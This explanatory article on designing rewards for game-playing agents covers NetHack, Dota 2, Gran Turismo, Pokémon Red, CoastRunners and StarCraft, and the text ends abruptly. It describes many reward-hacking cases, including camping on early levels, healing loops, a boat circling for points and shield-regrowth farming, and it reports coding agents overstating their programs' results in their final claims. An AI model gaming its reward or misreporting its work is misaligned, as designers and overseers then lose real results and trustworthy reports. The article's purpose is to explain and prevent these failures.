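# Defining progress for game-playing AI agents by shaped rewards, survival or self-scoring

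## What a game agent is told to pursue

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses its own moves. Researchers build such agents largely to test learning methods, since games are easy to run and require planning and navigation over long periods. An agent does not favour winning until someone gives it a definition of success that a computer can evaluate. The designer can write a reward function by hand, with points for things that seem useful, reward the agent for staying alive, or let it score its own results. In each case the agent's behaviour follows the definition, which may differ from what the designer wanted.

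### Learning from reward, in one game

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game played by typing commands into a text terminal. To win, the player must descend through more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor and climb back to the surface. Players call a win an Ascension. Death is permanent, and each new attempt starts at the top of a newly generated dungeon. The NetHack Learning Environment, released in 2020, is a version for training agents.

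In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including the map, the monsters, the character's health and hunger, and the contents of the pack. The agent sees only part of the state, because unexplored rooms stay hidden. An *action* is one keystroke, so throwing a dagger takes three actions (the throw command, the letter of the item and a direction). After each action, the *reward function* gives the agent a number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one game, from the first keystroke to death, victory or a step limit. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Today it is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action.

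The agent learns to increase the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its value.

A typical algorithm has the agent play many episodes, compares each return with the return it had predicted, and makes actions more likely if they preceded a higher return than predicted. The designer's goals can shape the agent's behavior only through that comparison.

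### When only the win pays

The reward function closest to the aim would give 1 for an Ascension and 0 for everything else. A program can easily detect an Ascension, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ascensions are so rare that rewarding them alone gives the agent nothing to learn from. An agent that has never won gets a return of 0 from every episode and soon predicts 0 as well. Comparing the return with the prediction then shows no difference between one action and another, so training doesn't push the policy in any direction. Researchers call a reward like this *sparse*.

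An agent will not get its first win by luck either. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful games last tens to hundreds of thousands of turns, and a single mistake can end one. Discounting adds to the problem, because with γ = 0.999, a win 100,000 steps ahead is worth less than 10⁻⁴³ of its undiscounted value at the start of the game. A γ closer to 1 gives the win more weight, but the return then also includes the good and bad luck of all those steps.

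Even if the agent did win, it would still have to work out which of its actions earned the result, a problem called *credit assignment*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names this as a particular difficulty of NetHack, because an action in one area of the game may have consequences far away. For example, a character who never explores runs out of food, faints and dies long after the decision to stay put, so the last few keystrokes before the death had little to do with it.

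### The score as a proxy

Designers therefore look for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the aim and changes more often. NetHack's own score is an obvious candidate, since it goes up with dungeon depth, monsters killed, gold collected and knowledge of objects. Cupiał and colleagues follow the common practice of using the change in score at each step as the reward. Without discounting, those changes add up to the final score, so an agent that maximises its return maximises only the score.

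The NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested this proxy with 483 entrants and 631 submissions over 144 days (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). Teams could train a learning agent or write a bot by hand. The organisers ranked entries by number of Ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. Nobody ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. The winner's median was 5,300, which the organisers place only just above a beginner's score. The average winning human game scores 6.98 million, although a player can win with as few as 12,200 points.

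Hambro and colleagues conclude that many teams sacrificed descent into the dungeon to raise their median scores. The competition rotated the starting character, and some characters, such as the Tourist and the Healer, are much weaker than others, so teams had a strong incentive to improve their worst cases. Some agents stayed on the top levels, where few monsters could kill a weak character. Some ended the episode early once the score had passed a threshold.

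Dharna and colleagues attribute the same behaviour to learning, writing that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters repeatedly. Learning is probably only part of the explanation, since hand-written bots took the top three places and Hambro and colleagues write of "intentional restriction" to the top levels. The best entry in the neural track, a hybrid called RAPH, was among those whose records show confinement to the first level. A neural network handled its fighting, but hand-written rules did the exploring, so the restriction looks like a programmer's decision. The proxy misled people as well as learning algorithms, so a better algorithm would not have fixed the problem.

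The challenge also shows that score is only loosely related to the aim of the game. The winning bot scored above 30,000 in about 1 in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, one of the strongest characters. That is roughly two and a half times the minimum score for an Ascension, yet the bot did not come near ascending in any of those games. Some expert players, meanwhile, try to ascend with the lowest score they can.

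Dharna and colleagues treat the camping as an instance of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among ordinary NetHack players, a high score generally goes with good play, so the score looked like a reasonable choice. But optimisation also finds ways of raising the score that ordinary players would never bother with, and the correlation does not extend to those.

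### Where agents stand now

Hambro and colleagues asked for a better measure, and researchers now commonly use one from BALROG, a 2025 benchmark that tests language models on games. It takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that an agent reached (the scales run to 50 and 30, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress). It then looks up in records of human games how often players who got that far went on to win, and keeps the larger of the two values:

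progress = max(p_depth, p_experience)

The starting position counts as 0% and an Ascension as 100%. In the tests by Cupiał and colleagues, the language model GPT-5 averaged 1.78% when it chose single keystrokes and 4.64% when it could use 78 ready-made routines such as "explore" or "descend stairs". The highest figures come from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents a searchable log of everything that had happened in the game. Its best episode reached 25.7% in a single run and 40.8% when the agent had five tries at the same dungeon. The best episode published before had reached 20.6%. These three figures are for best episodes, whereas the GPT-5 figures are averages. The 40.8% describes the humans who had got equally far, not the agent's own chance of winning.

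Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models on the score, which proved a better proxy for progress with ready-made routines than with single keystrokes. With the routines, training raised the average score of the model Qwen-3.5-4B from 216 to 675 and its average deepest level from 2.45 to 5.51. With single keystrokes, the same model's score rose ninefold, from 36 to 335, but its deepest level rose only from 1.17 to 1.54. The trained keystroke agent therefore scored higher than the untrained routine-using agent, though it had gone less deep. The gap between score and depth may reflect a preference for easy kills, but it could equally reflect the difficulty of finding the stairs one keystroke at a time. BALROG's measure also puts the trained keystroke agent ahead (1.94% against 1.49%), presumably because it too counts experience gained near the surface.

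### Who chooses, who weighs, who judges

Most definitions of progress amount to a *weighted score*, which is a sum of measured features of the game, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts. The approaches differ on three questions.

| | Who chooses the features? | Who sets the weights? | Who gives the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | The designer | The designer | Code that the designer wrote or took from the game |
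| Survival reward | The designer, who picks one: alive or not | The designer, through the size of the reward or penalty | The game's rules, which settle when a character dies |
| Self-scoring | The designer or the agent | The designer, or a program that sets its own weights | The agent, or a copy of the same model |

NetHack's score is a shaped reward, although its features and weights were chosen by the game's developers rather than by the researchers who train agents on it. The developers designed it for human players who already knew that the goal was to find an amulet. A survival reward gives the designer far fewer chances to make a mistake, but an agent may score well for a long time by hiding on the first level. Self-scoring is the loosest of the three categories, and can include systems in which the agent chooses the weights but doesn't judge its own progress.

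### Reward hacking and reward tampering

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means getting high reward without achieving the intended goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block over without stacking it. In the best-known case from games, a boat in CoastRunners circled for points instead of finishing the race.

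The definition does not require intent, although the term suggests it. The NetHack campers, for example, had no information that camping was undesirable. Whether a loophole counts as a failure depends on the purpose. Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher testing only whether an algorithm can maximise a given objective may take the flipped block as a good sign, but someone who wants the blocks stacked cannot. They also expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a strong learner can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

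*Reward tampering*, also called wireheading, is reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself, for example by overwriting the score in the computer's memory. This is possible only if the agent's actions can reach the place where the reward is stored or calculated. In the NetHack Challenge, the organisers ran each agent in one software container and the game, with its score-tracking code, in another, which prevented tampering. The camping still happened, because every point the campers collected was valid under the rules.

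These problems need different remedies. Isolating the measurement from the agent addresses tampering. If the reward function is at fault, the designer has to change what it rewards, and if an agent exploits a bug in the game, somebody has to fix the bug. Dharna and colleagues admit that the line between a bad reward and a badly constrained game is fuzzy, since the two together define the task. Self-scoring also makes it unclear what counts as tampering, because the agent itself produces the measurement.

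### Writing down the aim first

The designer's first step, before writing any reward function, is to state the aim in words and choose an *independent measure*, a test of the aim that is kept out of training and that the agent cannot influence. For NetHack, the aim might be "bring the Amulet back to the surface, and failing that, get as close to doing so as possible". The second half is needed because a usable measure has to distinguish between agents at the level they actually play. The challenge organisers ranked entries first by ascensions (completed games), but no entry had any, so the score decided the ranking. Hambro and colleagues suggest recording achievements along the way.

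BALROG's measure can serve this purpose only if no agent is trained on it. Depth predicts winning among humans partly because players who get deep tend to have built up a strong character first. An agent rewarded for depth could take a weak character straight down the stairs and get a high score before dying.

A designer who picks the measure after watching the reward climb will be tempted to pick one that climbs with it. Agents that test their own work show a similar weakness. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) had coding agents write programs to play an unpublished dungeon game, StarCraft II and Civilization, then ran the programs on games the agents had never seen. In 18 of 21 cases, the agent's final claim about its program was higher than the result on the unseen games. The agents' measurements during development showed no consistent bias, so the overstatement arose mainly at the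 end. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agents ended themselves, the last check used only dungeons they had already tried. One Civilization session ran for about 190 hours and produced a program that won 0 of 16 test games, while two other sessions with the same model and settings produced programs that won 12 and 16.

Twenty-one claims is a small sample, and these agents wrote programs instead of learning from reward, but the precaution is easy to apply to agents that do learn from reward. Researchers training a NetHack agent would keep a set of dungeons out of training and decide beforehand to report Ascensions, deepest level and experience level separately, with the score labeled as what the agent was rewarded for.

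## Writing a reward function by hand

With the aim in words and an independent measure chosen, the designer can start on the reward function. The usual procedure is to list the events that matter in the game, give each one a sign and a weight, and add them up after every step:

R = w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂ + … + wₙ·eₙ

Each e counts how much of an event happened during the step, such as monsters killed or gold pieces picked up, and each w is the reward for one unit of it. The program also needs a way to detect the events. *PokeRL* (2026), a project that trains agents on the Game Boy game Pokémon Red, detects them by reading the console's memory, where fixed addresses hold the player's position, the current map, the party size and whether a battle is under way.

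### The reward budget

A list of weights is easy to misread because a small weight on a frequent event can add more to the total reward than a large weight on a rare one. The designer can catch this before training by multiplying each weight by the most times its event could happen in one game and comparing the result with the reward for winning. The example below uses invented numbers for a dungeon game that lasts 10,000 steps.

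| Event | Weight | Most times in a game | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | +100 | 1 | 100 |
| Entering a new room | +1 | 60 | 60 |
| Killing a monster | +0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| Recovering one hit point | +0.05 | 5,000 | 250 |

Healing has the smallest weight, but a character can lose and recover the same hit points repeatedly. An agent that spends the whole game letting a weak monster hit it and then resting can recover 5,000 hit points and collect 250, more than the combined 200 for winning, exploring every room and killing every monster. No human would bother to do this, so the third column has to hold the most an agent could achieve, not what people normally do.

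Discounting further reduces the value of winning relative to healing. With γ = 0.999, a win on the last step is worth less than 0.005 at the start of the game, while healing half a point every step is worth about 25.

The designer could cut the healing weight to 0.002, which lowers the maximum healing reward to 10. But a potion that restores 20 hit points would then add only 0.04, which may be too small next to the other rewards to affect what the agent learns. A cap would also work, such as rewarding only the first 200 hit points healed. Or the designer could subtract the same amount for each hit point lost, so that losing health and regaining it gives a net reward of zero.

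### Weights for a five-player team

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, learned from a weighted sum of this kind. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and the game ends when one team destroys the other's main building, the ancient. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agent. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that the team drew up the rewards once, from its members' own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. These are most of the entries:

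| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5, by type | Every hero |
| Change in an ancient's health, as a fraction | 5 | Every hero |
| Gaining the Aegis, a rare item | +5 | Every hero |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Every hero |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
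| Change in own health, as a fraction | 2 | That hero |
| Change in own mana, as a fraction | 0.75 | That hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | +0.006 | That hero |
| Experience gained, per point | +0.002 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | That hero |
| Standing in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | That hero |

Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6, but a kill also brings in a lot of gold and experience, which have weights of their own, so the negative weight only trims the total reward. When two entries reward the same event, the designer has to consider their sum.

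By the budget test, the table seems badly out of balance. One barracks brings more reward than the win, and so does a hero's first 840 units of gold. A correction for game time partly offsets this by multiplying every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 45 minutes, a barracks brings about 0.6, and a hero needs some 8,300 gold to match the win. Berner and colleagues introduced the correction for a different reason. Heroes become so powerful late in the game that rewards of every kind are far larger then, and without the correction training would have concentrated on that stage and neglected the opening.

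Two more adjustments deal with the other players. From each hero's reward the program subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes, which makes the game *zero-sum*: whatever one team gains, the other loses. If both sides quietly collect the same amount of gold, neither earns anything by it. Within a team, a parameter called *team spirit*, written τ, sets how far the heroes share:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)·ρᵢ + τ·ρ̄

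Here ρᵢ is hero i's individual reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0 that hero keeps the full reward, with τ = 1 all five get 0.2, and with τ = 0.3 the hero gets 0.76 and each of the others gets 0.06. The designers wanted τ = 1 in the end, because the heroes win or lose as a team. Early in training, however, a fully shared reward makes it hard to tell whose action earned it. In their tests τ = 0 did best at the start, but τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 soon overtook it.

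Berner and colleagues ran a small-scale comparison between the detailed reward and a reward for winning alone. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from match results, on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scored 254. To the team's surprise, the agent rewarded only for winning reached 155, well above a hand-written bot at about 100. It needed far more games than the agent with the detailed reward and played the opening less well, though it had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The two agents also differed in time horizon, which was an hour for the win-only agent and three minutes for the other. With a three-minute horizon, a win 45 minutes away would have counted for less than a millionth of its value.

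In NetHack, an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing, probably because a beginner playing alone against the dungeon has no wins to learn from. OpenAI Five practised against copies of itself, so one copy won each game, and even a beginner's games included wins.

The detailed reward didn't match winning exactly, either. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero and found that the altered agent beat the original in about 55% of games. It earned roughly the same detailed reward as the original, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had never found the improvement.

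The lane penalty shows that a large correction to a reward function can turn out to have little effect. The map has three lanes, and at one stage the agents began moving through a single lane as a group of five, which earned them a lot of reward in the short run but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. The team responded by assigning lanes at random and penalizing any hero that left its own. At 0.15 per second, a hero outside its lane early in the game loses as much reward in 33 seconds as it gains from a win. Yet when the team later compared training with and without the lane assignments, they made little difference.

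### Charging for losses as well as paying for gains

OpenAI Five's health term subtracts reward when a hero loses health and returns it when the hero recovers, so the loop from the invented budget yields roughly zero net reward. The term is calculated as (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2 for a health fraction x, which assigns nearly half the total value to the first quarter of the health bar. Losing a given amount of health therefore reduces the reward most when the hero is close to death.

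The designers of Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI, used the same symmetry on purpose. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum, with separate weights for each of three tracks. The main term is the distance in metres that the car has advanced along the centre line since the last step. The other terms penalise leaving the track, touching a wall, letting the tyres slip and colliding, and reward passing.

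Rewarding progress alone produced fast laps but not race wins. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, since following earned plenty of reward and overtaking risked a crash. The passing bonus rewards the agent for every metre it gains on an opponent who is at most 20 metres behind or 40 metres ahead, and penalises it for every metre it loses. Without the penalty, the agent could have earned the bonus repeatedly by dropping back and overtaking the same car. Wurman and colleagues say they included the penalty for this reason, and that it also encourages the agent to defend its position.

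An agent for Pokémon Red shows what happens when the charge is missing. In this game the player walks around a large map, catches creatures, trains them in battles and defeats a series of gym leaders. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of Cerulean City, with four terms:

| Term | What it pays |
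|---|---|
| Event, such as a trainer battle or a step in a quest | +2 |
| Map coordinate not yet visited in this episode | +0.005 |
| Healing | 2.5 × the fraction of health restored, added up over the party |
| Levels of the party's Pokémon | 0.5 per level up to a total of 22, then 0.125 per level |

Restoring one Pokémon from zero to full health earns a reward of 2.5, more than a step in the story earns, and losing the health carries no penalty. Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur found a way to exploit this. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, and so do the wild Zubats in a cave called Mt. Moon, so the two could keep healing by draining each other almost endlessly. Just before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent walked to a Pokémon Center and collected one more healing reward.

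These agents averaged 399 heals per episode, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle. They also completed about 30 events, worth a total reward of 61, but none reached Cerulean City. If the average heal restored only 6% of one Pokémon's health, healing earned them as much reward as all those events.

Removing the term had mixed results. Without it, 26% of Bulbasaur agents reached the city, but Squirtle agents did slightly worse, dropping from 4.19 to 3.94 of 7 possible milestones. They had stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, which also set where the player restarts after losing a battle, so each defeat sent them back to the first town. A penalty for lost health would have stopped the loop and kept some reason to visit, but it might also have made the agent avoid the battles it needs to advance.

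### How large a weight should be

Pleines and colleagues also varied the weight for exploring. At the original 0.005 per new coordinate, the Squirtle agent earned about 21 per episode from exploring and 104 from events. With the exploration term removed, it reached 35 coordinates on average and no milestones. With the weight ten times higher, it earned about 164 from exploring and 33 from events. This agent avoided battles and menus to save steps, and only 4% of its episodes got past the first gym leader, compared with 99% at the original weight. It even explored less, reaching 3,284 coordinates rather than 4,275. The likely reason is that skipping the story left it less time and less of the map to explore, since every completed event extends the episode by 2,048 steps and progress in the story opens new areas.

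The discount factor acts as an additional weight on every reward, so a budget of undiscounted totals would not have revealed another of the agent's mistakes. In one experiment the agent chose its own first Pokémon, and it consistently picked Charmander, a poor choice against the first gym leader. Picking Squirtle, the best of the three, took one more keypress. Choosing any of them pays an immediate reward, and with γ = 0.997 a reward one step sooner is worth slightly more. The +2 reward for the gym battle comes over 3,000 steps later, so discounting shrinks it to about 0.0002, less than the value of a single new coordinate.

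The agents did as well without the level term. They reached 4.60 milestones without it and 4.19 with it, a difference well within the variation between five training runs, and their strongest Pokémon ended at about level 27.5 in both cases. Pleines and colleagues suspect that trainer battles, which the event term already rewards, provide all the experience the agents need. None of their variants got past the tree that blocks the third gym. To remove it, the agent has to find an item, teach a move to a suitable Pokémon and use the move from a menu, and no term in the sum rewards any of those steps. The researchers could add such a term, but they expect each addition to create new loopholes.

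Penalties also have to be the right size. *PokeRL* penalizes the agent for standing still, repeating a button and walking in loops. It settled on penalties between 0.02 and 0.2 after several attempts, to avoid overwhelming the positive rewards. The agent gets +1.0 for moving to a new tile, +0.2 per unit of distance, +0.5 for a first visit and +50 for catching a Pokémon. The separate first-visit bonus suggests that the agent also gets the +1.0 on tiles it has already visited. If so, each step around a loop still earns a net reward of 1.0 (1.0 for the tile plus 0.2 for distance, minus the largest penalty of 0.2), and 50 such steps earn as much as a catch.

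Penalties that are too high also cause trouble, as the GT Sophy team found with collisions. Racing stewards penalise a driver only for contact that was the driver's fault, and they judge fault in context. The team tried to write that judgement into the reward function, but as it modelled blame more precisely, stewards and test drivers increasingly found the agents much too aggressive, so it eventually penalised every collision regardless of fault. On the fastest track, raising that penalty made the agent timid, so the team kept it unchanged and added another for types of contact that a steward would probably call unsporting.

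A well-chosen penalty can also help an agent towards its main goal. While off the track, GT Sophy earned no reward for progress and received a penalty that grew with the square of its speed. When Wurman and colleagues removed the penalty, the share of clean laps fell from 98% to 90%, and lap times also rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds.

The team picked the final agent without relying on the reward. They filtered saved versions by lap times and collisions, put the rest through set tests and a tournament, and had a committee and test drivers choose. In July 2021 GT Sophy lost to a team of four leading players by 86 points to 70. It won the October rematch by 104 to 52, but its developers had changed the network, the training and the practice opponents as well as the rewards, so the win doesn't show how much the new rewards contributed.

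### What experts do with four numbers

Trial and error of this kind is normal. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, do it for an hour.

The task was a tiny game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Eating removes hunger for one step and works only if the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking removes thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% per step. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received $40,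 plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

To check a submission, Booth and colleagues computed the best possible behaviour under the participant's reward function and tested whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best behaviour under the plain aim. 83% of the reward functions passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of participants had submitted a reward function under which even an ideal agent would fail the task in some layouts.

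The main cause was a habit of grading situations. Most participants (83%) reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that the rewards should follow this order. One of them assigned 1.0 to the best state, −1.0 to the worst, 0.3 to hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to thirsty but not hungry. These are sensible grades, but an agent adds up its rewards, and it collects more by standing at the water and drinking forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Walking there gives 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 and eating once gives 1.0. If the agent then gets thirsty, the walk back gives −9, for a total of −5.3. Drinking for the same 19 steps gives 5.7. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and drawing up a budget is a way to make oneself remember it.

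Every algorithm available to participants could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, yet 97% of participants added something to the reward to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues also found that a designer who adjusts weights until the agent improves is fitting them to one particular training setup, which the paper calls *overfitting*. They took 5,196 reward functions for the game, trained agents on each with the same algorithm at two discount factors, and ranked the functions by how well the agents ate. The ranking at γ = 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at γ = 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order). Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With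 one of these algorithms, one participant's discarded version kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, and the submitted version for 0.2.

I trust the count of invalid reward functions more than the count of overfitted ones. A reward function here is either valid or not, but a participant who picked the best numbers for his own algorithm could count as overfitting without having made a bad choice. The study also covers only one small game and one hour's work. Still, professionals who make mistakes with four numbers are unlikely to do better with the 20 or so in the Dota table, unless they check the results as the OpenAI and Sony teams did. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps the algorithm learn, and treating the second as another training setting.

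### Limits in place of weights

Much of the difficulty lies in exchange rates. A designer who thinks "about one collision per race is acceptable" has to translate that into a fine measured in metres of progress, and can find out only by training whether the translation was right. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose stating the limit directly. The agent maximises its main return J, subject to a ceiling d on each behaviour that the designer wants to restrict:

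maximise J(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁, C₂(π) ≤ d₂, …

Here π is the policy and C₁(π) is how much of the first behaviour it produces on average. The training program still uses weights, but it sets them itself by what mathematicians call a Lagrangian method. It trains the agent on the main return minus a fine λ for each restricted behaviour, and after each round of training it adjusts the fine:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

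The step size η controls how quickly the fine changes. If the limit is one collision per race, the agent averages four, and η is 0.1, the fine goes up by 0.3. It keeps rising while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent has fewer collisions than the limit allows. Ideally, it settles just high enough to keep the agent within the limit.

Roy and colleagues tested the approach on movement tasks relevant to computer-controlled game characters. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that includes the paper, presents it as a way to reduce repeated rewriting of reward functions, which it calls counter-intuitive and prone to reward hacking.

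The designer still has to choose the main reward, the behaviours to restrict and the limits, and it may be impossible to satisfy all the limits together. A limit on the average number of collisions per race also permits nine clean races followed by one with ten collisions. Limits also don't restrict behaviour that nobody listed. In NetHack, a rule that the agent may spend at most 5% of its time on the first level would stop it camping there, but it could then camp on the second. If the main reward is for winning and the agent never wins, constraints don't supply the missing signal.

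### Reward code from a language model

The other alternative keeps the weighted sum but has a language model write it. Eureka, a 2023 system built on GPT-4, popularized this approach, mainly for simulated robots. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and wrote several candidate reward functions. Eureka trained an agent on each, and GPT-4 revised the best candidate based on the results. Eureka chose the best candidate using a *fitness metric*, a separate measure of success at the task that a person had to supply.

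*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), also from Sony AI, drops that requirement. A user describes the desired driving in text, and the system writes reward functions, trains agents and improves the reward functions over several rounds. The paper uses GT Sophy, with its expert-designed reward, as the baseline and reports that the generated rewards can produce an agent that races about as well as the best current ones, with little human intervention. Racing is a demanding test because experts spent years on GT Sophy's reward, but it also suits the method because people have written a great deal about how to drive a racing line, and the language model was presumably trained on much of it. A new game with unfamiliar rules would be harder.

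The method saves labour because it can try many more combinations of terms than a person would. This helps if which combination works depends on the training setup, as it did in Hungry Thirsty. The designer still has to describe the aim, and a description can leave out the same things as a formula. For example, a user who asks for a fast driver may forget to say what it should do about collisions. Dropping the fitness metric also means the system can no longer use it to reject a reward function that trains the wrong behaviour. A person or a model has to choose between candidates by judging the trained agents, and the designer needs an independent measure to check that judgement.

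## How agents exploit hand-built rewards

Many exploits of hand-written rewards are loops, in which the agent finds a way to repeat a rewarded event and earns more by repeating it than by playing on. The Bulbasaur agents that kept losing and regaining health did this, as did the NetHack agents that camped near the surface. Three other cases show in more detail why a loop earns more reward and what it takes to remove one.

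### Circling in CoastRunners

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained with the score as its reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

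The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a wide circle, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

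OpenAI did not report a fix for this agent, but it suggested learning from recordings of human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or having people rate the agent's episodes. It also suggested inferring a reward from many similar games, most of which reward finishing. A simpler remedy would be to reward distance along the course, as GT Sophy's designers did. If the reward also subtracts distance travelled backwards, a circling boat earns no net reward because the two halves of each circle cancel out.

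### What a loop is worth

A designer can work out in advance whether a loop will beat the finish. Suppose circling earns 1 every 10 steps and γ is 0.99. The first reward is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, the second 0.99²⁰, and so on. If the agent circles for ever, the sum is

γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 9.5

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 20 for crossing the finish line, which is 100 steps away. At the start, the bonus is worth 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 7.3, so an agent that maximises its return keeps circling. The bonus would have to be about 26 for finishing to give a higher return. The table shows what happens when the bonus stays at 20 and one other thing changes.

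| Change | Value of circling | Value of finishing | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 7.3 | Circling |
| γ is 0.999 | 99.5 | 18.1 | Circling |
| The finish is 200 steps away | 9.5 | 2.7 | Circling |
| Each circle takes 13 steps, because the targets return more slowly | 7.2 | 7.3 | Finishing |
| The route to the finish also has a target every 10 steps | 9.5 | 13.3 | Finishing |

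Raising γ is the usual way to give a distant goal more weight, but here it makes the problem worse. It raises the value of the finish from 7.3 to 18.1, but it also makes many more future circles count, so the bonus would now have to be about 110 to outweigh them.

With a bonus of 26 or 110, finishing is the best policy, but the agent still has to discover it. A boat that steers at random will probably hit a target long before it crosses a finish line 100 steps away. Training then reinforces whatever led to the target, and the agent may settle into the loop without ever collecting the bonus.

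In the last two rows of the table, the race changes but the reward function doesn't, and the agent's choice reverses. So the reward function alone can't be at fault. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about the real game. They doubt that the boat would have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had no lagoon.

### StarCraft shields that grow back

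The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit of one army, and the game's built-in program controls the other. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) define the aim as winning the highest possible share of battles, and they count any battle that runs out of time as a defeat.

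A reward for winning alone would be sparse, so the designers also rewarded damage. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula, which in words is:

R = damage dealt to enemies + 10 for each enemy killed + 200 for winning the battle

Damage means points removed from an enemy's health or shield. Attacks on the Protoss, one of the game's factions, must deplete a unit's shield before they reduce its health, and the shield regenerates if nobody hits the unit for a while.

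In an account published by Dharna and colleagues, Samvelyan says the agents learned to exploit their reward. When they had the chance to kill a Protoss unit, they instead repeatedly let its shield recover and shot the shield down again.

The reward weights made this worthwhile. In one of the challenge's battles, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which have to come close to strike. A Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). Killing all five without letting their shields regrow earns 750 for damage, 50 for the kills and 200 for the win, or 1,000 in total. Each shield that the Stalkers let regrow and then remove again adds 50, which is five times the reward for a kill. Removing four regrown shields adds as much as winning. The agents can still win if they collect these extra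 rewards first and kill the Zealots just before time runs out.

These weights come from the released version, and the early version that the agents exploited may have used different ones. Any version that rewards shield damage and ignores regrowth has the same loop, though a large enough reward for a quick win could outweigh the reward from the loop.

Dharna and colleagues write that the team patched the exploit, but don't say how. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight remake of the challenge, notes that the original scales its rewards to keep returns from exceeding 20, but that regeneration can still push them higher. Agents could therefore apparently still earn some reward from regrown shields after the patch. Subtracting a point of reward for each point regrown would cancel this gain, as the health term in OpenAI Five's reward did for healing. Agents later exploited the challenge's simulator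 as well.

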